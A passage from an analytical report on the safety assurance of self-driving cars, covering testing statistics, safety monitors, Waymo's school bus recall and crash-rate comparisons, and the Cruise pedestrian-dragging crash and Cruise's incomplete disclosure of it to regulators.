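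A better release rule would set a minimum detection rate for each kind of road user and require engineers to examine every case where the old version found a person and the new one missed them. With only 50 examples, though, a fall from 45 to 42 might be chance. If engineers keep adjusting the model until it passes on the same 50 images, the test gradually becomes part of the training, so they need fresh examples. They also have to retest the checks around the model, because a threshold that suited version 2's errors may not suit version 3's.

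Molloy and McDermid point out that an over-the-air update can change a vehicle's behaviour overnight, so what a supervising driver has learned about its weaknesses may be out of date.

Re-approval under ISO/PAS 8800 is meant to catch such changes, but it conflicts with the pace of software development. One of Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld's interviewees said it makes no sense to complete a safety case for each of thousands of updates. This is a fair objection to repeating all the paperwork by hand, but a weaker one to repeating the tests, because computers can largely run them by themselves and leave people to review the cases that got worse.

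### End-to-end driving

Most of these methods assume that perception and planning are separate. In end-to-end driving, engineers train one large network to turn sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking commands.

This removes some of the faults described above. The network need not be limited to a list of categories, and if it is trained on recordings of careful drivers, it might learn to slow down for a mobility scooter that nobody labelled. But if the recordings contain few scooters, the gap remains, and engineers no longer have the detection scores for each kind of object that might have revealed it. The network may also copy the recorded drivers' bad habits.

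Inspection becomes harder because there may be no list of detected objects to examine. Without one, Molloy and McDermid's guidewords have no hand-over point to apply to, and engineers can't check a requirement about the size of boxes. They can train the network to report objects as an extra output, but the path it chooses may not depend on that report, so the car could show a passenger a pedestrian on the screen and still plan a path through her.

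Engineers can still test behaviour by running the same simulated scene with and without a person on a scooter and checking whether the planned path changes. Such paired tests work for any design, but they cover only the situations somebody thought to include. They also don't show why the car reacted, which makes it harder to predict whether it would react in a slightly different scene.

### Whether learned systems can be assured

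*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) raises the possibility that some learned vision software is "intrinsically unverifiable" against the properties that matter for safety. Formal verification proves that software meets a precise specification, and nobody has precisely specified what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image. Engineers can sometimes prove that small changes to a particular image will not alter the model's output, but Bloomfield and colleagues argue that this is not evidence that the whole system is robust.

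They recommend designs that depend less on learned components, but do not conclude that companies should give them up. These designs combine different kinds of sensors and software with safety monitors that watch both the car and its surroundings. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that runs beside the AI component, detects failures that the component does not report, and puts the system into a safe state. The monitor can be much simpler than the component it checks. For example, engineers can fully specify a rule that the planned path must not cross a space where lidar detects something solid.

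Restricting where and how fast a car drives also helps. At 15 mph a car needs to detect people at a much shorter distance than at 45 mph, and on a closed bus lane it meets fewer kinds of road user. Burton expects that for many applications, engineers will be unable to make a convincing safety argument without such restrictions.

However, a monitor can have the same blind spots as the model. If engineers choose its thresholds using the same labelled objects, it might catch 90% of the model's misses overall but almost none of those involving scooters. Bloomfield and colleagues warn against assuming that failures are independent and recommend measuring how they coincide. Restrictions on use also depend on the car recognising where it is, and the hands-off feature that Abbaspour and colleagues analysed could misidentify the car's location.

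The sceptical claim is correct if assurance means proof that a camera model will detect every person. Engineers can still limit the harm from the model's errors with a monitor that relies on a physical measurement, such as free space ahead, and shares neither labels nor training data with the model. The original lidar check in the seaside town did this until engineers raised its threshold. Such a monitor gives much weaker protection against objects that its sensor cannot distinguish from harmless clutter. Showing that these cases are rare enough requires statistical evidence from the road.

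## Testing, software fixes and the limits of safety statistics

Road testing yields a count of what goes wrong as a fleet drives many miles. For common events, such as scraped bumpers, the count soon gives a reliable rate. But deaths are so rare that a fleet may drive for years without one, even if it is no safer than human drivers. Engineers therefore need a way to work out how much evidence of safety a record without deaths provides.

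### What a clean record proves

Suppose an event happens with probability *p* on each mile, independently of every other mile. The probability that a fleet drives *n* miles without one is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*).

The tester wants a run so long that a fleet with rate *p* would get through it cleanly only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−*pn*) = 0.05 gives *pn* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

*n* ≈ 3/*p*.

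Under the statistical rule of three, 3/*p* miles without an event give 95% confidence that the event rate is below *p* per mile. The 95% means that a fleet with rate *p* would pass this test by luck one time in 20, not that the fleet has a 95% probability of being safe.

In 2022, US roads saw about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, and the rate has stayed between roughly 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). To show that its cars kill people less often than that, a company would need

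3 ÷ 0.0000000134 = about 224 million miles

without a death. With the lower rate of 1.1, the distance rises to 273 million miles. In October 2025, Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), so the test would have taken it more than two years. A single death during the test would raise the requirement from 224 million miles to about 354 million, and a second to about 470 million.

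By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to its *Safety Impact* web page. That is more than the 224 million miles needed for the zero-death test, but the test cannot be applied directly to the page's figures because they combine deaths with serious injuries. The national death rate is also a poor comparison for Waymo's driving because it includes rural highways, lorries and motorcycles.

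The same formula works for encounters as well as miles. If a car mishandles one school bus in 5,000 and engineers write a fix, they need about 15,000 encounters without an error to be 95% confident that the fault has become rarer. Even if the fix did nothing, the fleet would have a 37% chance of getting through 5,000 encounters without an error, so an error-free week or two may be only weak evidence that the fix worked.

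Simulation can produce 15,000 encounters overnight, but 15,000 replays of 20 recorded buses are closer to 20 tests than to 15,000, because the software will probably handle every replay of a recording in much the same way. The formula also assumes that somebody would notice an error, and a city whose buses carry no cameras may appear to have no violations.

### Old miles and new software

Every calculation so far has treated the fleet as one unchanging driver, but companies replace the software every few weeks or months. Anyone who adds up miles from different versions assumes that each version is at least as safe as the one before. Retraining or a change to ordinary code can break this assumption by undoing an earlier fix.

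Waymo released a new version of its driverless software on 20 August 2025 and had it on most of its cars by mid-September. It began replacing that version on 5 November, after about eight weeks of wide use. At two million miles a week, the version drove roughly 16 million miles. Human drivers with the national average death rate would have caused about 0.2 deaths over that distance, with an 81% chance of causing none. The version's record therefore could not have shown whether it caused deaths at a higher or lower rate than human drivers.

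More common events are much more useful for judging a single software version. Waymo's benchmark implies that human drivers would have had about 60 injury crashes in 16 million miles on the same city streets. If the new software had had injury crashes at that rate, Waymo would have known within weeks.

Engineers can still use some of the earlier evidence after a software change. They can list what changed, rerun old scenarios on both versions and examine every difference in behaviour. If only the parking software is new, most of what they know about motorway driving still holds. This argument is weaker when the change affects a function that many others rely on, such as predicting what other road users will do. Waymo changed that function in August 2025.

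### Waymo's school bus recall

In its recall notice, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said it had designed its cars not to hold up certain vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In Reason's terms, this rule was a latent condition, because by Waymo's account it did no harm around school buses until the August release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on to get out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing.

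Waymo's own monitoring found the first known case, which the company dates to 22 September. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The same day, a news report showed a Waymo car in Atlanta stopping at a side street and then driving around the front of a school bus, close to children who were getting off. That report led NHTSA to open a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. The agency had only one incident but, citing how many miles the cars drove, judged that there was a high likelihood of earlier similar ones. This was sensible, because when one case reaches the news, there have usually been others that nobody filmed.

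Events then moved quickly:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Waymo's engineers investigate a rise in bus violations and identify the fault |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to issue a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5 November | Waymo begins installing the fix, and tells the Austin school district that updates are in place |
| 17 November | Waymo finishes updating all affected cars |
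| 20 November | Austin's schools ask Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

The recall required no further work on the cars because Waymo owned them all and had already updated them. Waymo knew of no collisions linked to the fault, but it knew of 12 traffic citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. It reported that the fix had passed validation but did not say how many bus encounters the tests included.

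Austin's school buses have cameras that record passing vehicles, so the school district could count violations without relying on Waymo. In a letter on 20 November, the district complained of five violations since Waymo's assurance on 5 November, and put the average at 1.5 a week, according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*. Waymo refused to suspend its service during school hours. NHTSA's head of defect investigations emailed Waymo, citing the 19 violations the district had documented and asking whether the company had developed a fix and planned a recall.

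The five November violations are weak evidence that the fix failed, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November and some cars may have been running the old software. Later violations are harder to explain this way. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, the latest on 12 January.

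By the rule of three, two full school weeks without a violation would have been enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen below the earlier 1.5 a week. But Austin recorded five more violations between 20 November and mid-January. If about five of those eight weeks were school weeks, seven or eight violations would be expected at the old rate, and five or fewer would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The fix may have helped, but Austin's count through mid-January provides little evidence that it did.

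Waymo relied on a software fix alone around school buses, but went further a few months later, after its cars had trouble in construction zones. According to its recall notice to NHTSA (2026), the company restricted motorway driving until it could identify and address the causes, began updating the software on 16 June 2026 and started to resume motorway trips on 25 June. Such restrictions limit the harm if the fix turns out to be incomplete.

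### NHTSA's recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether an earlier recall had fixed the problem. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which is based on the filing, reports that NHTSA had identified a large number of incidents, most of them after 17 November 2025. NHTSA kept the total confidential. It also plans to determine what caused the later incidents. A recall query is not a finding that the fix failed, but it can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall.

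A majority of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it removed most of the problem, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty version was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, whereas almost a year passed between the fix and the query. As an invented example, suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix, or about 2.2 a week, and the fix cut the rate by two thirds. There would be about 22 more over the next 30 school weeks, a majority of the total. NHTSA would need to divide the incidents by the number of bus encounters in each period to see how much had changed.

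Even so, a complete fix would have prevented further incidents of the same kind. Either the November software did not fully remove the fault, or the cars were also passing buses for other reasons. At least one incident did have another cause. On 12 January, the car stopped correctly and moved off only after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If any of those happened before the August release, the fault that prompted the recall cannot explain them. The recall addressed one cause of cars passing stopped buses, but children crossing the road need protection from all of them.

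In its reply to the query, Waymo said it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The lack of citations is better evidence of improvement than the November 2025 validation. The 12 citations in the recall notice came over about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. At that rate, Waymo would expect more than 30 citations in 20 school weeks, and the chance of none would be negligible. Either the cars have improved or the police have become much less likely to cite them.

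Citations are an incomplete measure, however; the first case Waymo identified did not lead to one. NHTSA could compare the citations with video from school buses and Waymo's own records of every stop. It may well find that the November fix was inadequate but that later changes have largely solved the problem.

### Waymo's crash rates

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), the most recent peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's researchers, covered 56.7 million miles with no human driver. It used police reports and traffic volumes from the same areas to estimate how often people crash, and divided the crashes into 11 types. Waymo's crash rate was furthest below the human rate for collisions between vehicles at intersections. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), an earlier study by the same group, at 7.1 million miles, had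 found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than for human drivers.

On its web page, Waymo has since extended the method to 271.3 million miles. Journal reviewers approved the method but have not checked each update. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published an independent analysis, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. It covers crashes from 2021 to 2024, before the version with the school bus fault existed.

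| Analysis | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | About 50 million | Serious enough that a person would report it to police | 68% fewer |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Any injury | 81% fewer |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Any injury | 82% fewer |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% fewer |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% fewer |

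The main difficulty in comparing robotaxis with human drivers is that companies must report far more crashes than people do. IIHS notes that drivers leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported, while a robotaxi company had to report even a scraped undercarriage until the rules changed in 2025. IIHS's researchers therefore read the company reports and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes for driverless Waymo cars, while human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance. The difference would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 136 crashes, which is hard to believe.

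Waymo adjusts for the same problem by raising the human injury-crash rate, assuming that 32% of these crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The choice of benchmark matters more in individual cities. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco streets it serves, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. Its own rates in the two cities are close, at 0.67 and 0.56. Measured against the human rate in Phoenix, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would be 66% instead of 90%.

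The published figures imply about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. Chance could easily move a count this small up or down, and a rough 95% interval for the reduction runs from 85% to 99%. Waymo also leaves out cases whose severity it could not confirm because it had not yet obtained the police report.

None of these weaknesses is nearly large enough to account for the difference. Waymo's cars almost certainly have fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver on the streets where they operate. This result should not be applied to other companies, because they do not publish their mileage and IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo. IIHS also warned that the current data collection system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

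### How a fault hides in the average

Waymo's cars could have a good crash record and still have a persistent fault around school buses, because crash totals only record harm that has already happened. The illegal passes in the recall caused no collisions, so they added nothing to any of the counts above. But when a car drives past a stop arm, it removes a safeguard, and safety then depends on no child stepping out, or on the car braking in time if one does.

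Even if the school bus fault had injured children, the average might not have shown it. Waymo's figures imply 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024. If the fault had injured ten children in ten separate crashes, the total would have been 193 and the reduction would have fallen from 82% to 81%. Those injuries would be unacceptable even though the cars had avoided more than 800 other injury crashes, especially when the cause was a single fault that engineers could correct.

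In Waymo's data, rear-end collisions fell by 48%, much less than the 96% for intersection crashes. As a result, they make up almost half of the injury crashes involving Waymo's cars, compared with about a sixth in the human benchmark, even though their rate has roughly halved. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* uses such shares to compare driverless cars with human drivers. This method requires no mileage data, so it covers every company that reports to NHTSA, but it cannot show whether any kind of crash has become rarer.

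Breaking down crashes by type is useful only if the breakdown includes the right category. None of Waymo's 11 crash types is "stopped school bus", and such a category would contain no crashes. The company would need a separate measure, such as violations per 10,000 school bus encounters, with a limit that triggers restrictions on driving.

Software faults are also distributed differently from human ones. A driver who ignores school bus stop arms endangers children on one or two routes, and other drivers do not copy the habit. Waymo stated in the recall that all 3,067 vehicles had the defect, so they could all make the same error on the same morning if they met the same circumstances. The fleet's errors have a common cause even if its overall error rate is low, but one good fix also improves every car at once.

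Whether Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers around school buses is still in dispute. Waymo's safety chief has claimed that they are better, and the company's Safety Board considered figures on human violations before deciding on the recall. Koopman replied in a footnote to his newsletter article *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the available data suggest the cars are perhaps ten times worse. He gave no calculation there, and Waymo has said only that its cars encounter school buses "thousands" of times a week. A fair comparison would need violations per encounter for both Waymo's cars and human drivers, counted by the same cameras.

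### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) reports that the collision happened within two blocks of the school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB's preliminary account, based on video, is that she had just got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign and crossed between it and the vehicle ahead. She had minor injuries and did not need to go to hospital, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

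Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. In the statement, which Blad quotes, the company added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. It said the difference demonstrated the car's safety benefit.

The model represents an unimpaired driver who is always watching the source of danger, which is a stricter standard than the average driver in the crash-rate studies, who is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo's figures are also plausible. If the car and the modelled driver both braked at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, the car would have needed to start braking only about 0.3 seconds earlier, and a computer can easily react that much faster than a person. An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph, because the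 energy depends on the square of the speed. However, peer review of the model does not cover the measurements Waymo fed into it for this crash.

Koopman objects that the comparison begins too late. The modelled human driver is already travelling at 17 mph when the child appears, and the model covers only how quickly that driver brakes. A careful and competent driver would have seen the school traffic, the children and the stopped vehicles, and might have slowed down before the child appeared. He regards a child stepping out between cars at drop-off time as an ordinary event that any driver should expect.

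A short calculation shows how much the approach speed matters. When a car brakes at a constant rate, the square of its speed falls by the same amount over each foot of road. Waymo's car went from 17 mph to 6, and

17² − 6² = 253, whose square root is 15.9.

If the car had begun braking at the same spot and just as hard, but from 15.9 mph, about 1 mph slower than it was going, it would have stopped before reaching the child. The modelled human, who reacts later, would have had to be travelling at about 10 mph. That figure rises to up to about 14 mph if reacting took a full second, because a slower car also covers less ground in that time. The calculation is only a guide, since it assumes that the child came into view when the car was in the same place. Still, a modest reduction in speed could have mattered as much as the car's faster reactions.

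Koopman's objection is therefore a good one, but it does not establish that the car was driving carelessly, because 17 mph may already have been a reduced speed. He assumes that Waymo would have mentioned any extra caution, which is reasonable, but Waymo's silence does not prove there was none. NHTSA opened its evaluation to determine whether the car had exercised appropriate caution near the school. It also expects to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in school zones and whether they keep to the speed limits there.

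Waymo's pedestrian statistics also don't show whether the car in the Santa Monica crash was going too fast for the street. The company counts 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian where human drivers would have had 93, and the Santa Monica crash is presumably among the 7. Waymo's cars can hit far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do even if one of them was going too fast on this street. Waymo could resolve much of the argument by publishing the car's speed over the block before the crash and how fast parents and other local drivers pass the school at the same time of day.

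## Cruise's crash response and disclosure

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran over a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with severe injuries. More than 100 people at Cruise had heard about the dragging before the company briefed federal and state officials the next day, but nobody told those officials. Within three months, California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company had lost its chief executive and a quarter of its staff.

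Most of the public evidence comes from a filing by Cruise (2024) to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides. The filing contains two reports that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with officials and reporters, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the two reports' timelines and drew engineering lessons from them, which neither firm had tried to do.

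### From the crosswalk to the final stop

Shortly before 9:30 p.m., the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light on Cyril Magnin Street at Market Street, with the Cruise car in the kerb lane. Both set off when the light changed. A woman then entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

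| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| -7.9 | 5.5 | Woman enters the crosswalk |
| -5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| -4.8 | | Predicted paths of the Nissan and the woman are consistent with a collision |
| -2.9 | 17.6 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| -2.0 | | Cruise's software begins to lose track of her |
| -0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
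| -0.25 | 19.1 | Software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | Cruise car hits her; software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | | Left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | Car stops |
| 1.83 | | Car moves again, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | | Wheel sensors disagree, and the software begins a stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | Car stops for good, 20 feet further on |

The software had been tracking the woman for half a minute before the crash. Its predictions put her and the Nissan on a collision course, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. It predicted that neither would enter the Cruise car's lane, and the car kept accelerating.

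Koopman also objects to the earlier acceleration. The car more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because the software predicted with high confidence that she would be gone in time. He thinks this may have broken a California rule that drivers must slow down when approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The rule also allows any other action that protects the pedestrian, so it is debatable whether the car broke it, but a slower car would have had more time to respond to what followed.

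In its announcement of the two reports, Cruise said that its car "unavoidably struck her". The recorded speeds suggest otherwise. Between the Nissan's impact and its own, the car covered about 77 feet. At 17.6 mph it needed about 15 feet to stop, if it braked at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity. That left

77 − 15 = 62 feet, or about 2.4 seconds, in which to react.

By the same calculation, only 0.2 seconds remained once she had landed in the car's lane. The figures assume that she would have landed in the same place whatever the car did.

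Exponent cites research in which drivers took two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Exponent also says in its summary that the Cruise car might not have avoided her even if its software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with a margin of 2.4 seconds, since a computer can begin braking in a fraction of that time. Koopman cites a stopping-distance calculation in Exponent's report and says that even braking at the moment she entered the lane would have prevented the impact.

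### Why the car moved again

Exponent found no failed sensor, computer or brake, and no software fault that could have contributed to the incident. As in the Tempe crash, the main problem was a functional insufficiency in the design.

After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response according to how severe the impact seemed, which depended partly on which side of the car had been hit. In this case a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but a side impact led to an "outermost lane stop", in which the car drove to the edge of the road before stopping. The software inferred where the impact had occurred from the object's last tracked position. By then the woman was low and close to the front bumper, and the car's body hid all but her raised leg from the lidar sensors. The leg pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the side of the car.

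The software got the pedestrian's position wrong. Better recognition of people would not have corrected this, because the collision response rules already treated every object other than a vehicle as a vulnerable road user.

The car was also already in the outermost lane, so it should not have needed to move. But its map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, and the software did not classify the spot as a place to stop. This was an ordinary data error, so functional insufficiency does not explain the whole event. Koopman replies that maps will always contain errors and that the decision to move after a crash has to be safe despite them.

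One of the car's side cameras recorded the woman's feet and lower legs throughout the dragging. The software detected her legs briefly but did not classify or track them. Her body resisted the car's motion, which made a front wheel spin. The wheel sensors' readings eventually differed enough to trigger a stop, though the software had not recognised that anyone was under the car. Without that trigger, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet, the distance it could travel while searching for a place to pull over.

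### The pull-over rule

Engineers had a good reason to make cars pull over, because a robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane blocks other vehicles, including ambulances. San Francisco officials had complained repeatedly about stranded Cruise cars, and Koopman suspects this criticism encouraged the company to automate the manoeuvre. He cannot confirm this because Cruise blacked out much of Exponent's account of the design.

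Moving the car after a collision is safe only if the software has correctly located the person who was hit. This is especially hard because a person who has been run over is low, close to the car and out of view of many sensors. The same blind spot led the software to misjudge the woman's position at impact and then to miss her under the car, so both checks failed from a common cause. Until then the rule had been a latent condition, harmless in minor scrapes because nobody was under the car.

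The car began moving again 0.05 seconds after it stopped, too soon for anyone to intervene. Remote assistance staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, or about three seconds after the first stop. Koopman (2024) argues in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that a car that has hit a pedestrian should wait for remote confirmation before it moves.

Waiting for a remote worker's decision would cause little disruption on a city street. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one collision in 200 leaves a person trapped under or against the car, and that each wait lasts two minutes. The company would block a lane for a total of 400 minutes, spread over 200 collisions, for each person it avoided dragging. The balance is less clear on a motorway, where another vehicle may hit the stationary car. A remote worker can also make a mistake, as in Austin, but if the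 car stays still by default, someone has to give a wrong instruction before it can do harm.

Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, called the crash an extremely rare "edge case". The exact sequence was unusual, but a car that moves after a collision can cause harm in other ways. Bauranov's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* describes a Waymo car that hit a metal barrier eight months later and scraped five parked vehicles as it tried to pull over with the barrier still attached. Bauranov also says that NHTSA's crash records contain further cases of robotaxis that kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets. These cases show that the hazard was not confined to Cruise, but he gives no count, so they don't show how common it is.

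In November 2023 Cruise recalled the driving systems of 950 cars. It told NHTSA that its new software would have kept the car stationary after it hit the woman.

### How the news travelled inside Cruise

People who had been watching the car or standing near it knew important parts of what had happened hours before the managers running the response did.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:29 p.m. | The crash; remote assistance staff in Arizona connect within five seconds |
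| 9:32 p.m. | The car sends them a 14-second video that ends before the dragging |
| 9:37 p.m. | Emergency workers at the scene ask remote staff to keep the car still |
| 9:49 p.m. | Cruise logs the crash as "Sev-1", a minor collision |
| 10:17 p.m. | More Cruise contractors reach the scene |
| 11:31 p.m. | Cruise raises the crash to "Sev-0", its most serious level |
| 12:53 a.m. | Cruise publishes a statement that does not mention the dragging |
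| 2:14 a.m. | A 45-second video showing the dragging becomes available, but nobody receives a notification |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer tells the crisis channel that the car moved with the woman underneath |
| 6:00 a.m. | The crisis management team discusses the dragging |
| 6:28 a.m. | Staff receive a link to the 45-second video |
| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discuss the dragging |

A Cruise employee interviewed the remote assistance staff about a week later. According to the notes, one had seen the woman flung onto the bonnet and heard bumps, and another had seen the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not check these accounts, because one declined an interview and the other did not respond. Koopman concludes that the remote team seemed to know of the dragging almost immediately. The notes support a slightly weaker claim, since the staff could have seen the impact and the movement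 without realising that the woman was under the car. Even so, anyone who had seen a person land on the bonnet had good reason to question the label "minor".

Koopman also found no sign that anyone working for Cruise had called the emergency services. A bystander did so about two minutes after the crash.

At the scene, one contractor saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped. He took more than 100 photographs and videos, some of which showed this trail. Staff normally posted such pictures to a shared channel, but someone instructed him to bring his phone to a Cruise building instead. He believed this was to protect the woman's privacy. The pictures reached the company's incident database at 2:23 a.m., and Cruise has no record of who opened them.

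The car marked the full video as urgent and uploaded it first, but staff received it late because Cruise's system notified them only when all the car's data had been processed, more than four hours later. In the meantime, the engineer who raised the alarm had worked out how the car had moved from data held by the remote assistance centre. When he posted his message, 77 people were in the channel. By the end of the 6:45 meeting, 109 people had attended at least one of the two meetings where colleagues discussed the dragging.

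### What officials and reporters heard

Cruise planned to brief officials by playing the 45-second video and answering whatever they asked. Notes show that before the call with NHTSA, the deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue". The team prepared an answer in case NHTSA asked about it, but did not plan to bring it up.

The engineer played the video over his home internet connection, and it kept freezing. On one attempt he paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Afterwards, a Cruise lawyer who had been on the call told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car moved again. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video less than three hours after the call, but nobody phoned the agency to explain what it had missed.

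NHTSA required companies to describe events before, during and after a crash, but Cruise's first written report ended with the impact. The paralegal who wrote it did not know that the car had then dragged the pedestrian. Koopman points out that the deputy general counsel and the communications director both approved a draft that left out the dragging.

For the next report, due after ten days, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates on the incident and, in particular, on the pedestrian's condition. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning that he had no news of her condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions and reported that nothing had changed. The school bus prompt in Austin also combined two questions that received a single "no". Cruise finally described the movement in its third report, on 3 November, after General Motors urged it to.

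Accounts differ on how much of the video the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, saw on 3 October. The DMV said the video it watched ended when the car first stopped. All but one of the Cruise employees who attended the meeting said the engineer had shown the full version, though several recalled it freezing. An examination of his computer did not settle the question. Quinn Emanuel judged that Cruise had probably played or tried to play the full video, and that the officials might have missed the ending because of the connection or because they were too shocked to watch.

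The video played without trouble at a meeting that afternoon with San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials, who noticed the second movement and asked to see it again. Two of the Cruise employees present had never watched the full video, and one described the moment when the car started again as a "jolt of lightning". The DMV officials are therefore unlikely to have seen the ending clearly and missed the second movement. Whichever version the engineer played, Cruise could have told them about the movement in one sentence.

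By contrast, Cruise showed reporters a video that stopped at the impact and told them the car had come to a complete stop immediately afterwards. Staff had drafted that statement just after midnight, when they believed it was true, but they were still giving it to reporters the next afternoon, hours after senior leaders had discussed the dragging. When Forbes asked about the dragging on 5 October, Cruise decided not to respond.

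### Why nobody corrected the account

Cruise had a playbook for its most serious incidents that assigned roles and set out what to do at each stage. At least one employee told Quinn Emanuel that colleagues had abandoned it because it was "too manually intensive". More than 200 people joined the crisis channel, but nobody was responsible for checking what Cruise had told each agency. Different employees briefed different officials, and some watched the full video for the first time during those briefings. The chief legal officer said he did not know about the dragging when he went into the DMV meeting. Cruise disbanded the crisis team that evening, less than a day after the crash.

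The remote assistance staff and most of the Cruise workers at the scene were contractors, and Cruise had no reliable way to pass what they knew to the people in charge. The crisis team did not ask the remote staff what they had seen, and no procedure seems to have required them to report it. A manager who read only the crisis channel would not have learned of the dragging for six hours. Koopman recommends that companies include this sharing of information in the response plan, highlight any possible injury, and practise the plan regularly.

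Cruise's focus on the press made its response worse. Early reports blamed the robotaxi for the whole crash, and the fire department's statement did not mention the Nissan. Cruise had a legitimate complaint and a video to prove it. But senior staff, who described themselves as "under siege" and "drowning", spent the night on almost nothing else. By the time they learned about the dragging, the company had already published its account of the crash. According to one participant, leaders decided to stand by that account because editing it would damage their credibility.

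On the afternoon of 3 October, engineers and safety staff asked whether Cruise should ground its fleet until it had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it because they thought there was too little data to justify a shutdown, given the cars' overall record of one pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. That record was weaker evidence than it may have seemed, because a single event in five million miles is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about one per million. The engineers also needed to know what a car would do the next time somebody was lying under it, which the overall injury rate didn't measure. They had only one such case, the woman who had just been dragged.

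Cruise could have kept its cars on the road with restrictions, such as requiring every car to stay still after a collision until a remote worker had checked it. Instead the fleet kept driving, apparently with the same pull-over rule, until the DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. The company paused its driverless cars in other states a few days later. Keeping the fleet on the road may also have made it harder for managers to be candid with regulators. If they had disclosed that the car drove off with a woman underneath, they would have had to explain why hundreds of others could still do the same.

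### What each report left out

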